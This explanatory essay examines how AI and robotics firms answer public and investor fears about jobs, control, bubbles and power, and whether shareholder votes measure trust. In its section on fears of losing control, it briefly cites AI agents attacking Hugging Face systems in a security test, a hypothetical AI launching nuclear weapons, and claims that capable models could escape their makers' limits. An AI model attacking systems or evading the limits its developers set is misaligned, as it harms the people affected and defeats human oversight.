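# How technology firms answer public and investor fears about advanced AI, and whether reassurance builds trust

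## What people fear, whom companies must answer, and what trust means

On 3 December 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told shareholders at its annual meeting that "the most likely future is actually universal high income, not basic income". According to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, he expects to get there by having Tesla build millions of human-shaped robots called Optimus, which would take over virtually all physical work.

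Musk was speaking to investors, but he was also answering the fear, heightened by his own plans, that machines will take people's jobs. Companies that build advanced AI models, or the robots that run on them, now face such fears all the time, and their executives respond at shareholder meetings, in interviews, in advertising and in published safety commitments. A reassurance is a statement meant to reduce fear of a company's technology or plans, whether or not it comes with proof. Whether it makes people trust the company depends on what they fear, what they want from the company, and what trust means.

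### How far the technology has come

Some of what people fear from AI software is already happening, but most of what they fear from humanoid robots has not happened yet. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, according to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that AI was advancing "drastically faster" and citing models' growing ability to help build their successors, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*.

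Driverless taxis are on the road too. Tesla runs a service in four Texas cities, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026) reports that Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, and that remote operators take over when one gets stuck.

Tesla's Optimus robot is not yet on sale. Musk expects Tesla to be making a useful version at scale around the end of 2027, but in MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) he cautions that mass production is much harder than building prototypes. Some roboticists doubt the whole design. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a factory-robot company, told CNN that legs are unnecessary in a manufacturing plant and that every extra joint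 needs another motor and gearbox. As early as 1988, the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that it is far easier for computers to match adults on intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at walking and grasping.

### The fears

**Job loss** is the most familiar fear. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who appears in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, pictures self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock, loading and unloading, with no place for him. Others worry less about mass layoffs than about entry-level jobs that never open up. AI executives have fed both worries. Amodei warned in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A promise of universal income addresses lost wages, but workers like Theusch still don't know who will pay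 it or when.

**Loss of control** can mean a model acting on its own against people, or people using a model to hurt others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found more Americans worried about misuse than about models acting alone. Elon Musk has described an AI seizing military systems and ordering a nuclear launch. In TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, he cites an OpenAI security test in which AI agents attacked systems belonging to the software platform Hugging Face, and argues that capable enough models could escape the limits their makers set. People might also gradually lose the ability to make decisions without AI, which testing models for dangerous behaviour before release would do little to prevent. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, nearly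 twice as many people rated this a high risk as rated human extinction one.

**Physical danger** from driverless cars and household robots is a narrower concern. A taxi that makes a mistake at a junction is a product-safety problem of a kind regulators have handled for a century, unlike the robots that kill everybody in *Terminator*, the film Theusch brought up. Crashes and injuries can be counted, so outsiders could check a company's claims about them more easily than its claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

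Some people fear **concentrated power**, meaning that AI will succeed and a few firms will own it. Proving that AI models are safe might not address this fear. When CBS News (2026) asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted to gain power for themselves and replace human workers. Political spending adds to the suspicion. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that AI billionaires, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

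AI runs in **data centres**, which are warehouses of computers. Most Americans oppose having one built in their community. In the poll that Birnbaum describes, they gave electricity costs, water use and noise as the main reasons, none of which concerns how intelligent the models are.

**Wasted capital** mainly worries investors. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The return depends on whether customers find AI worth buying, and the evidence was mixed. TechSpot reported a survey from late 2025 in which 68 percent of chief executives planned to raise AI spending, though fewer than half of their current projects had earned back their cost. If the expected profits never arrive, share prices based on them will fall, which is what people mean when they call AI a bubble.

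### Two audiences

The public and shareholders hear the same executives but want different things from them. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation. Investors ask mostly about revenue. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, answered "No" when Peck (2026) asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*.

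Peck also found investors who saw the danger as an advantage for AI companies. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were focused on the revenue these companies could earn. The reasoning is that if models are powerful enough to threaten everyone, governments and businesses that could once choose whether to buy AI must buy it to defend themselves. The same claim of vast power can therefore attract investors and alarm everyone else. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

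Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the industry's September 2026 appeals for a slowdown self-serving, on the grounds that a slower race would protect the leading American firms from Chinese and open-source rivals. The timing counts against the simplest form of this allegation, because Anthropic had warned of catastrophic risk for years before it had shares to sell to the public. But a warning can be both sincere and profitable, and the profit makes it harder for listeners to tell whether the warning is sincere.

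Investors and the public have different concerns about AI, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Investors have practical fears too. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Peck that he worries far more about an operational failure than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a substantial part of its market value after it shipped a faulty software update. Others feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies and dilute existing shareholders. In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), institutional investors were about as likely as the public to put reinvestment in the workforce among their top uses for AI profits. That survey covered only 102 investors and asked about companies that adopt AI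 rather than those that build it, but its results suggest that shareholders care about more than returns.

### What trust is

Much research on trust builds on a definition from management scholarship. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Trust is needed only when the truster has something to lose. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

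How much people trust depends partly on temperament, since some trust strangers more readily than others do. In this model, the rest depends on three judgements about the other party.

- *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. A company may be superb at training language models and have no record at all in building mechanical hands.
- *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which people judge partly by whether deeds match words. A company that openly pursues profit at any cost does follow a principle, but it has integrity only in the eyes of someone who accepts that principle. An investor and a neighbour of a data centre could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about its integrity.
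- *Benevolence* is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. This is probably the hardest for a company to show, because most of what it does for its customers also earns it money.

Mayer and colleagues stress that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and AI companies offer plenty of examples. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) describes Facebook's face-recognition feature, which made a "faceprint" of users who opted in and tagged them in photographs automatically. Few people doubted Facebook's ability to do this, but its integrity was in doubt because users could not tell how the company would store the data or what else it might do with it. After a backlash, Facebook put the feature on hold.

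Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could produce a different split. A young office worker may think Anthropic is honest, since the forecast is unwelcome news about its own product, and still doubt that a company selling the technology that causes the layoffs cares what happens to the worker. With Musk, the doubt may be about ability. A shareholder can believe that he wants abundance for everyone and still wonder whether Tesla can deliver it, since Musk has admitted how hard the robot's hand is to build.

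A reassurance can therefore fail by addressing a doubt the listener doesn't have. Better robots are evidence of a company's ability, but they may be bad news to someone who doubts its benevolence, because a more capable machine is a better replacement for a worker.

Applying the model to a large company takes some care. Mayer and colleagues built it to describe trust between two people inside an organisation, and they expected integrity to matter most early on, before the truster has much evidence of benevolence. Most people never get past that early stage with an AI developer. Researchers also define ability, benevolence and integrity differently. Prissé and colleagues count transparency as part of ability, whereas Mayer and colleagues connect openness with integrity or benevolence, so two studies of "ability" may not have measured the same thing.

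Trust in a company is also different from trust in what it makes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies separately. A passenger may think a driverless taxi is safe but distrust what its maker says about jobs. Use is even weaker evidence of trust in a company. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative or when some outside control protects them. An employee whose manager requires a chatbot will use it regardless, so a growing number of users does not show that people trust the company. Approval of AI is also different from trust. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, while half said it was good for them personally.

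### Reassurance, demonstration and well-placed trust

At the December meeting, Musk said that Tesla was not aware of anyone being injured while using its robotaxis. That is a reassurance, and listeners learn from it only what Tesla says it knows. A demonstration is an act or published record that outsiders can check. A full list of crashes, with the miles driven, would be a demonstration if outsiders could compare it with police or insurance records.

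A promise to provide a demonstration is still only a reassurance. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, and Musk has suggested that leading developers test one another's models before release. Either plan would produce demonstrations if companies carried it out. Some acts fall between reassurance and demonstration. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was not offering Mythos for general sale, but it was much harder for them to assess the danger the company gave as its reason. OpenAI gave a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. It later released the model, and the Straits Times column observes that nothing happened beyond greater intrigue about OpenAI's work.

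Demonstrations reduce how much people must take on trust, but they never remove the need for it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a text hosted by the University of Cambridge, argues that people with proof have no need to trust, and that trust matters because every guarantee is incomplete. Even an audit requires someone to trust the auditor. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she also warns against expecting audits to win the public over, because trust fell during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability in public life. She attributes the fall partly to real malpractice and partly to evidence that non-experts could not use. An AI company could behave better because it had to publish hundreds of pages of test results, yet gain no trust from publishing them.

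That is not necessarily a failure, because more trust is not always better. O'Neill's *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose clients trusted him with their savings and lost them. Misplaced distrust also does harm. Parents who wrongly distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. O'Neill wants people to place and refuse trust intelligently, giving more to the trustworthy and less to everyone else.

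By that standard, a reassurance that makes the public trust careful and careless companies equally does the public no good, even if it helps the companies. A useful message helps people tell the two apart, which will sometimes mean trusting a company less. Opinion polls cannot show whether a message has done this, because they measure only how many people trust a company. Its trustworthiness is much harder to measure, partly because, as O'Neill observes, the untrustworthy have to hide what they are.

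## What executives tell shareholders, and how shareholders vote

Once a year, a listed company holds a meeting at which shareholders elect directors and vote on other business. Executives usually speak there too, and can answer shareholders' worries about AI. The votes measure support for management much better than they measure belief in what management says, so they are limited evidence of whether reassurance works.

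### How an annual meeting works

Tesla's meeting of 13 June 2024 is a fairly typical American example. According to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript* (2024), the company's general counsel began by telling shareholders that they would deal with 12 items of business before hearing from Elon Musk. He warned that forecasts might be wrong. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, spoke about the year's achievements, and the general counsel then declared the polls open.

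Tesla had been collecting votes for weeks before Musk spoke. Shareholders who don't attend the meeting can send a *proxy*, an instruction that lets someone else cast their votes for them. Since many had voted in advance, and Musk spoke only after the formal business, his speech can't have had much influence on the result.

Shareholders can also ask questions, though companies handle them differently. At SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, the founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, takes questions from small investors. In 2026 one of them, a self-described "simple housewife", asked him to put her son on the board, according to Mint. Microsoft meets online, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, answered questions that shareholders had submitted before the December 2025 meeting, GeekWire reports. A company that collects questions early can prepare its answers and choose which questions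 to take, so many shareholders may be worried about a subject that never comes up.

Investors can file a shareholder proposal, a request that all shareholders vote on and that usually doesn't bind the company. Under a federal rule dating from 1942, a company must print eligible proposals in its *proxy statement*, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. Gensler (2022), in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*, written when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), counted 13 grounds on which a company may leave a proposal out. For example, a company may do so if it has already substantially done what the proposal asks, or if too few shareholders supported the proposal in the past.

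If the proposal goes on the ballot, the board prints its own statement beside it, usually urging shareholders to vote against it. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, opposed every shareholder proposal on its ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists the board's reasons, and the most common was that Alphabet already did enough. When shareholders asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI, the board replied that its existing frameworks provided comprehensive oversight. When they asked about the risks of AI-generated misinformation, it replied that governance under the company's AI Principles already reduced those risks. In both cases the board pointed to an existing process, which is little help to shareholders who doubt that the process works.

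### SoftBank and the bubble question

Son's shareholders have mostly asked him about money, and he has mostly responded by talking about the future of humanity. In June 2023, after SoftBank had lost nearly $7 billion in a year, he showed them a chart on which human progress stayed almost flat until an upward leap labelled "Birth of Superhuman". *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears* (Shin, 2023) reports that one shareholder challenged him over the company's performance and its lack of focus on AI. Son said he regretted "big mistakes". The shareholder wanted SoftBank to do more with AI, which was nearly the opposite of the public's complaint.

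A year later Son told shareholders that SoftBank's mission was to bring about superintelligence, which he expected to exceed human abilities by a factor of 10,000. Bridge and Uranaka report in *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* that he acknowledged his plans for AI robots would take "immense capital" and that SoftBank couldn't pay for them alone. The investment firm Elliott, which had reportedly built a stake of more than $2 billion, wanted SoftBank to buy back $15 billion of its shares, but Son said he had no plans to do so.

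At the meeting on 24 June 2026, Son addressed fears that AI was a bubble and that capital was being wasted. For an industry at such an early stage, he said, "calling it a bubble is an insult", according to Outlook Business. But a bubble can form at an early stage, and early investors can lose their money even if the technology has a long future. SoftBank's own shares fell roughly 90 percent within a year of their peak in February 2000, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (2026), even though the internet went on to transform commerce.

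SoftBank has invested about $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of around 13 percent, so a worried shareholder would want to know what happens if OpenAI disappoints. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan to help pay for its latest investment and has also borrowed against the stake. S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank's credit because the exposure could leave the group short of cash. According to The Next Web, Son dismissed the bubble question without addressing any of these risks.

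Son complained that investors undervalued his work. SoftBank's assets were worth some 74 trillion yen, twice the company's stock market value, and he asked shareholders how long he would have to fight to convince them. The gap is only weak evidence that investors distrusted him, because investment companies often trade below the value of their assets for other reasons, including tax and debt.

Hood answered the same fear at Microsoft with figures. She called the company's AI investment "demand-driven spending" and pointed to roughly $400 billion that customers had already contracted to spend. She added that margins were stronger than at a comparable point in Microsoft's cloud expansion. Shareholders can check much of this against audited accounts, so her answer came closer to proof than Son's did. It was still incomplete, because the value of the contracts depends on whether customers can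 pay.

Son also addressed the fear that machines will replace people. He told the 2026 meeting that superintelligence would not do that, because it was "a tool for human advancement, a colleague and a partner". He didn't explain what this would mean for jobs. At the same meeting he boasted that SoftBank was probably the first company in the world "to have robots manufacturing robots at scale". People who assemble machinery for a living might reasonably conclude that superintelligence will work alongside others but not them.

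Son's answer is no clearer about control. He promised both a tool, which does what its user wants, and a partner, which has some say, without explaining who would be in charge of something 10,000 times more intelligent than a person. He also told investors that SoftBank would pursue superintelligence "without holding anything back", which is reassuring to shareholders afraid of missing out but alarming to anyone afraid of losing control of the technology.

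### Tesla, Terminator and the robot army

At Tesla's 2024 shareholder meeting, Musk listed what Optimus might do, from teaching children to playing the piano, and joked that he hoped it would not become something from *Terminator 2*, according to Parkinson in *Robotaxis, 30 billion humanoids, $45 trillion market cap*. He then forecast at least one humanoid for every person, and probably two, which could mean 20 or 30 billion of them. The joke showed that he knew what people feared, but it did not explain how Tesla would stop a robot from hurting anyone.

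By October 2025, Musk was linking the danger to his own job. Tesla's board wanted shareholders to approve a share award for him that could be worth nearly $1 trillion, but ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise big investors on how to vote, had recommended against it. On a call about Tesla's quarterly results, Musk said he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if their advice could then get him removed. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), filed shortly before the November vote, includes the remark in the transcript of a television interview with Denholm.

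Denholm said in that interview that the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence", because Musk wanted enough votes to ensure that "bad things can't happen with the AI". She said the board would have given him votes without the money if it could have. Other technology companies have founders' shares with extra votes, but she said a company can create those only before it goes public. The board therefore separated the votes in the award from the financial value, which Musk cannot collect for at least seven and a half years. To earn the full award, he must also raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion.

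Musk's argument treats loss of control as a question of who is in charge, so it reassures only people who trust him. People who fear concentrated power are afraid of one man having a robot army and enough votes to keep it. That much voting power also weakens an outside check, since shareholders' power to replace a chief executive is one of the few ways to stop a bad one. In Musk's favor, somebody has to control the robots, and scattered investors who follow an adviser's recommendation aren't obviously a safer choice, but this doesn't show that he should be the one in control.

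Shareholders approved the award in November 2025, and Musk came on stage among dancing robots. Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting* reports that he promised Optimus would "actually eliminate poverty". He also suggested that people who commit crimes might go free, each followed by an Optimus that would stop them from offending again. He meant this as a humane alternative to prison, but it may not have reassured listeners who worry about surveillance. The shareholders who spoke against the board had more ordinary complaints, and one of them, John Chevedden, called the directors "lapdog enablers".

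On 3 December 2026 Musk went further, saying that the combination of superintelligence and humanoid robots was the only path he could foresee to a good future, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Infobae reports that he also expected money to lose its relevance within about ten years, partly because superintelligent machines would find dollars too cumbersome to use. He reasoned that energy capacity might triple every year for a decade, which would multiply it about 59,000 times and support an economy large enough to satisfy everyone, though he admitted that a lot can happen in ten years.

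He told the same audience that Tesla's shares would be worth a lot, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast that money will stop mattering. Both can be true only if owning Tesla still gives people a claim on what the robots produce. In that case, people who own no shares have to rely on "universal high income" actually arriving.

#### Promises about Optimus

Shareholders can check some of Musk's forecasts against later events. In November 2025 he announced that Optimus would go into production in 2026. By December 2026 he expected a useful robot at scale only around the end of 2027. Customers would "probably" be able to get one in about a year, according to Fakti.bg. The first robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work in industry, and home use would follow as output grew. Musk also guessed that robots might eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue.

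Whether Tesla kept the 2025 promise depends on what counts as production. 凤凰网科技 reports that Optimus had already gone into production in Fremont, California, on a line that Tesla intends to expand to a million units a year. MarketBeat, however, describes a line that Tesla was still bringing into operation. On a generous reading, Tesla started making Optimus in 2026, but outside customers were still waiting for their first robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) judged nearly everything in the latest announcements to be a target rather than something Tesla had delivered.

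Musk had also promised to start production of Tesla's Cybercab taxi in 2026. Molla later reported that low-volume production began that April, and *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung* reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 of them running in Texas by December. Musk was less accurate about where the taxi service would expand. In 2025 he named Las Vegas and Phoenix among the next places, and in December 2026 he named both again. His dates have some value, but they have been more reliable for a product that resembles what Tesla already makes, and a walking robot with working hands is much further from that.

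#### What Tesla's shareholders voted on

The 2026 ballot covered only the election of directors, an advisory vote on executives' pay, and the choice of auditor, so shareholders did not vote on any of this. Musk won 95.5 percent of the votes cast on his re-election, and 86.4 percent backed the pay. Denholm got only 75.4 percent after both ISS and Glass Lewis recommended voting against her.

The result for Denholm also casts some doubt on Musk's complaint about the advisers. He had said that many index funds simply vote as ISS and Glass Lewis recommend, but three-quarters of the votes went against their advice. Tesla may be unusual, because it has many small investors who vote their own shares, and Musk's large holding also counts.

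### What shareholders have asked for on AI

At other companies, shareholders have voted on proposals about AI itself. Microsoft's meeting in December 2025 had six shareholder proposals, most of them related to AI or the cloud services that run it. William Flaig, who runs an investment research firm, wanted a report on whether AI might censor religious and political speech. He quoted George Orwell's *1984* and an answer he got from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, that the risk lay in how people deploy AI.

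Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the meeting that the company was building technology that people "can delegate to, they can steer, they can control", and that fairness, security and privacy had become part of "everyday engineering practice". His assurance about control addresses the fear that AI will escape its users. But two of the proposals dealt with the risks of customers using technology they fully control to violate human rights, and of Microsoft storing data in countries whose governments might violate them. Giving customers more control does not reduce these risks and may increase them.

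Microsoft's board opposed all six proposals, and shareholders rejected them. The table gives Microsoft's official count for the five most relevant to AI, along with results for comparable proposals at Amazon and Alphabet. The last column estimates what Alphabet's result would have been without the founders' special shares.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | In favour | Without founders' shares (estimate) |
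|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.48% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.36% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship risks in generative AI | 0.69% | – |
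| Amazon, before 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.79% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Written duty for the audit committee to oversee AI | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |

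Support varied widely. Proposals with an openly political purpose did worst, and two at Alphabet about viewpoint diversity and content moderation got about 0.2 percent each. But the proposal about Alphabet's training data got more support than any other AI proposal there, even though its sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, is a conservative advocacy group. Investors seem to have cared more about whether a request concerned a recognisable business risk than about the sponsor's politics.

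Shareholders at Microsoft and Alphabet have hardly voted on the fears that executives discuss most. None of the proposals at either company was about jobs lost to AI or a model that escapes human control.

#### Microsoft and the misuse of its cloud

Support was highest where proponents could point to something specific. The human rights proposal asks Microsoft to assess whether its checks work in "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud products, according to the text for the 2026 vote published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice centre. Microsoft prepared for the 2025 version by adding material to its proxy statement a month before that year's meeting. *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) describes a new review portal and stronger human rights checks. The proposal still received more than a quarter of the votes.

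Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting*. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) sets out the case for it. The proponents say that Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of its technology failed to identify misuse, and that a second review, which began only after journalists had reported the problem, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. They also say the summary Microsoft published in June 2026 didn't explain how it had investigated. The proponents are campaigning for votes, but their claims explain why a promise of better checks wasn't enough. Microsoft already had checks, and the proponents want evidence that those checks detect misuse.

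The 56 investors behind the new version together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times what last year's group held but still a tiny fraction of the company. The other three shareholder proposals concern climate reporting, data operations in conflict regions, and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive, according to *Microsoft Aktie*. The board opposes all four proposals.

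#### Proposals that never reach the ballot

Nothing on Amazon's 2026 ballot dealt directly with what AI models do. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists four shareholder proposals, and the closest concerned how data centres affected the company's climate commitments. All four failed, Barchart reports. A year earlier, shareholders also rejected a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's human rights risks, according to GeekWire. A proposal for a report on AI data use received 10.79 percent support, according to *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC* from PRI, an international network of investors.

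In PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, a group of investors objected that Amazon had left certain proposals off its 2026 ballot, and blamed the board committee responsible for governance. A shorter ballot therefore doesn't mean that shareholders had stopped worrying, and a count of votes on AI leaves out any proposals excluded this way.

A proposal can also have an effect without winning, or even before the vote. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the 2026 proposal about AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case where a proposal influenced the company. The timing alone can't show that, because a board may set up a risk committee for many reasons. In any case, the committee met only once in 2025.

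### What founder control does to the numbers

Vote percentages at Alphabet mean something different from those at Microsoft because Alphabet's share classes carry unequal votes. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold nearly all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but have 58.9 percent of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 percent of the votes, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it.

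Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but anyone can estimate how outside investors voted. On the proposal about AI training data, 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast were in favour. Class B shares account for 8.36 billion of the total. If insiders cast all of those votes against the proposal, 37.6 percent of the remaining 4.01 billion votes were in favour.

This is the highest figure that the totals allow. If some insiders didn't vote, or voted for the proposal, support among outsiders was lower. Even so, the correction can greatly change how companies compare. Similar requests got 13.36 percent support at Microsoft, which has no special class of founders' shares, and 12.21 percent at Alphabet. Alphabet's outside investors may have been nearly three times as likely as Microsoft's shareholders to want the report, although the two groups look about equally concerned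 in the uncorrected figures.

Insiders' ten-vote shares can hide how much support a proposal has among outside shareholders. At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1 percent of the total vote, even though an estimated 96 percent of outside votes favored it. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through ten-vote shares, so raw percentages there understate outside support too. At Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, a proponent of a human rights assessment says 56 percent of investors who weren't insiders voted for it.

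### What a vote says about trust

Even a corrected percentage is a poor guide to whether shareholders believe an assurance. The 95.5 percent vote for Musk shows that Tesla's investors want him on the board, but they may not expect universal high income, or even Optimus in 2027. Denholm had argued a year earlier that Tesla's share price included a premium because of Musk. A shareholder who didn't believe his dates could still vote for him to protect that premium.

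Votes against a proposal are just as hard to interpret, because ballots don't record shareholders' reasons. One investor may believe the board when it says that existing oversight is enough. Another may think AI is dangerous but see no use in one more report, and a third may follow an adviser. Similarly, a shareholder who votes for a report on training data may trust the company and want more detail about a legal risk.

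Shareholders are also a self-selected group. People who think an AI company is reckless, or that its shares are a bubble, tend not to buy them, and shareholders who lose faith can sell. Those who remain are likely to be more trusting than the public, so a large majority for management is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. For the same reason, a large minority against management is more notable. More than a quarter of the votes at Microsoft supported a demand for proof that its human rights checks work, and those votes came from people with a financial stake in the company's success.

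There may soon be fewer such votes. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that it exceeded the agency's authority and intruded on state law (SEC, 2026). Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that investors would generally have to prepare and send out their own materials unless state law or a company's own rules required it to print their proposal. Religious orders and small funds, which sponsor many of the proposals about AI, may struggle to afford that. Microsoft has nevertheless agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

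## What companies tell the public

Shareholders can question an AI company's executives at its annual meeting, but other people hear from them in interviews, conference talks, essays and advertisements. The messages differ a great deal. In September 2026, one chief executive told Americans there was no chance of the world ending by 2030, while another warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.

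### Denying the danger

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, flatly rejected the fear of losing control of AI. He said in an interview that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who had written that AI developers earnestly believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang called such predictions irresponsible and "not grounded in science".

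Scientists can't show that something that has never happened has a probability of exactly zero, so listeners have to take Huang's word for the number. The interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, given how much Nvidia earns from AI. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on companies deploying AI safely, and that its value would fall if they didn't. Nvidia has a lot to lose, with a market value of $5.3 trillion, but a company can badly want to avoid a disaster and still underestimate the risk of one, especially while it profits from going faster. By the same argument, Americans should trust the AI developers whose warnings Huang rejects, since they too would suffer if their products did great harm.

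Huang's full position was milder than the number alone would lead readers to think. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang considered safety concerns legitimate and wanted companies to put engineers to work on them. He opposed new regulation, arguing that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry already cover the harms. That is a reasonable answer for a robot that breaks someone's arm, but liability law mostly works by making companies pay afterwards, which is little comfort to anyone worried about a disaster too large for a company to pay for.

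### Promising abundance

Elon Musk accepts that AI will be disruptive but promises it will leave people better off. At the White House on 29 September 2026, seated beside President Trump, he predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone in the world would get better medical care than anyone in the room then had. Gulf News' *Musk argues AI revolution will transform work* reports that he also compared today's workers with human computers, the people who once calculated bank interest and scientific results by hand. People still had work after those jobs disappeared, and Musk suggested that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition to AI.

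The comparison to human computers doesn't fit Musk's larger forecast very well. Those workers could find other jobs because electronic computers did little except calculate. If robots take over physical work and superintelligence takes over mental work, people may have no similar alternative and would depend on the "universal high income" he has predicted since at least 2023.

Gulf News lists what that income would require, including cheap and reliable robots, plentiful energy, and a way to spread the gains beyond the people who own the machines. Engineers can work on the first two, but spreading the gains depends on ownership and taxes, so Musk can't keep his promise just by building better technology. The International Monetary Fund has found that AI can increase wealth inequality even in scenarios where it narrows some wage gaps, partly because richer households own more capital.

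At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk gave an unusually frank reason for his optimism, saying that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong, rather than a pessimist and right" (Dawn, *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos*, 2026). That may be good advice about how to feel, but it is a poor reason for a truck driver to rely on Musk's forecast, because the driver would lose far more than Musk if it were wrong.

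### Talking about jobs

Most executives at Davos made a more modest promise, that AI would create new jobs as old ones disappeared. Huang told the meeting that energy, chips and data centres were already creating work, with higher pay for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. "Jobs, jobs, jobs," he said. Data centres do create construction work, but many of those jobs end when the building opens, and an accountant who loses her job can't easily become an electrician.

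Dawn also reports that Amazon was then planning a second round of cuts, as part of a goal to eliminate about 30,000 corporate jobs. By contrast, BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, said the world's largest asset manager saw AI as a way to expand rather than to cut staff, and was focused on keeping headcount flat as it grew. That should reassure its current employees, but not graduates hoping to work there.

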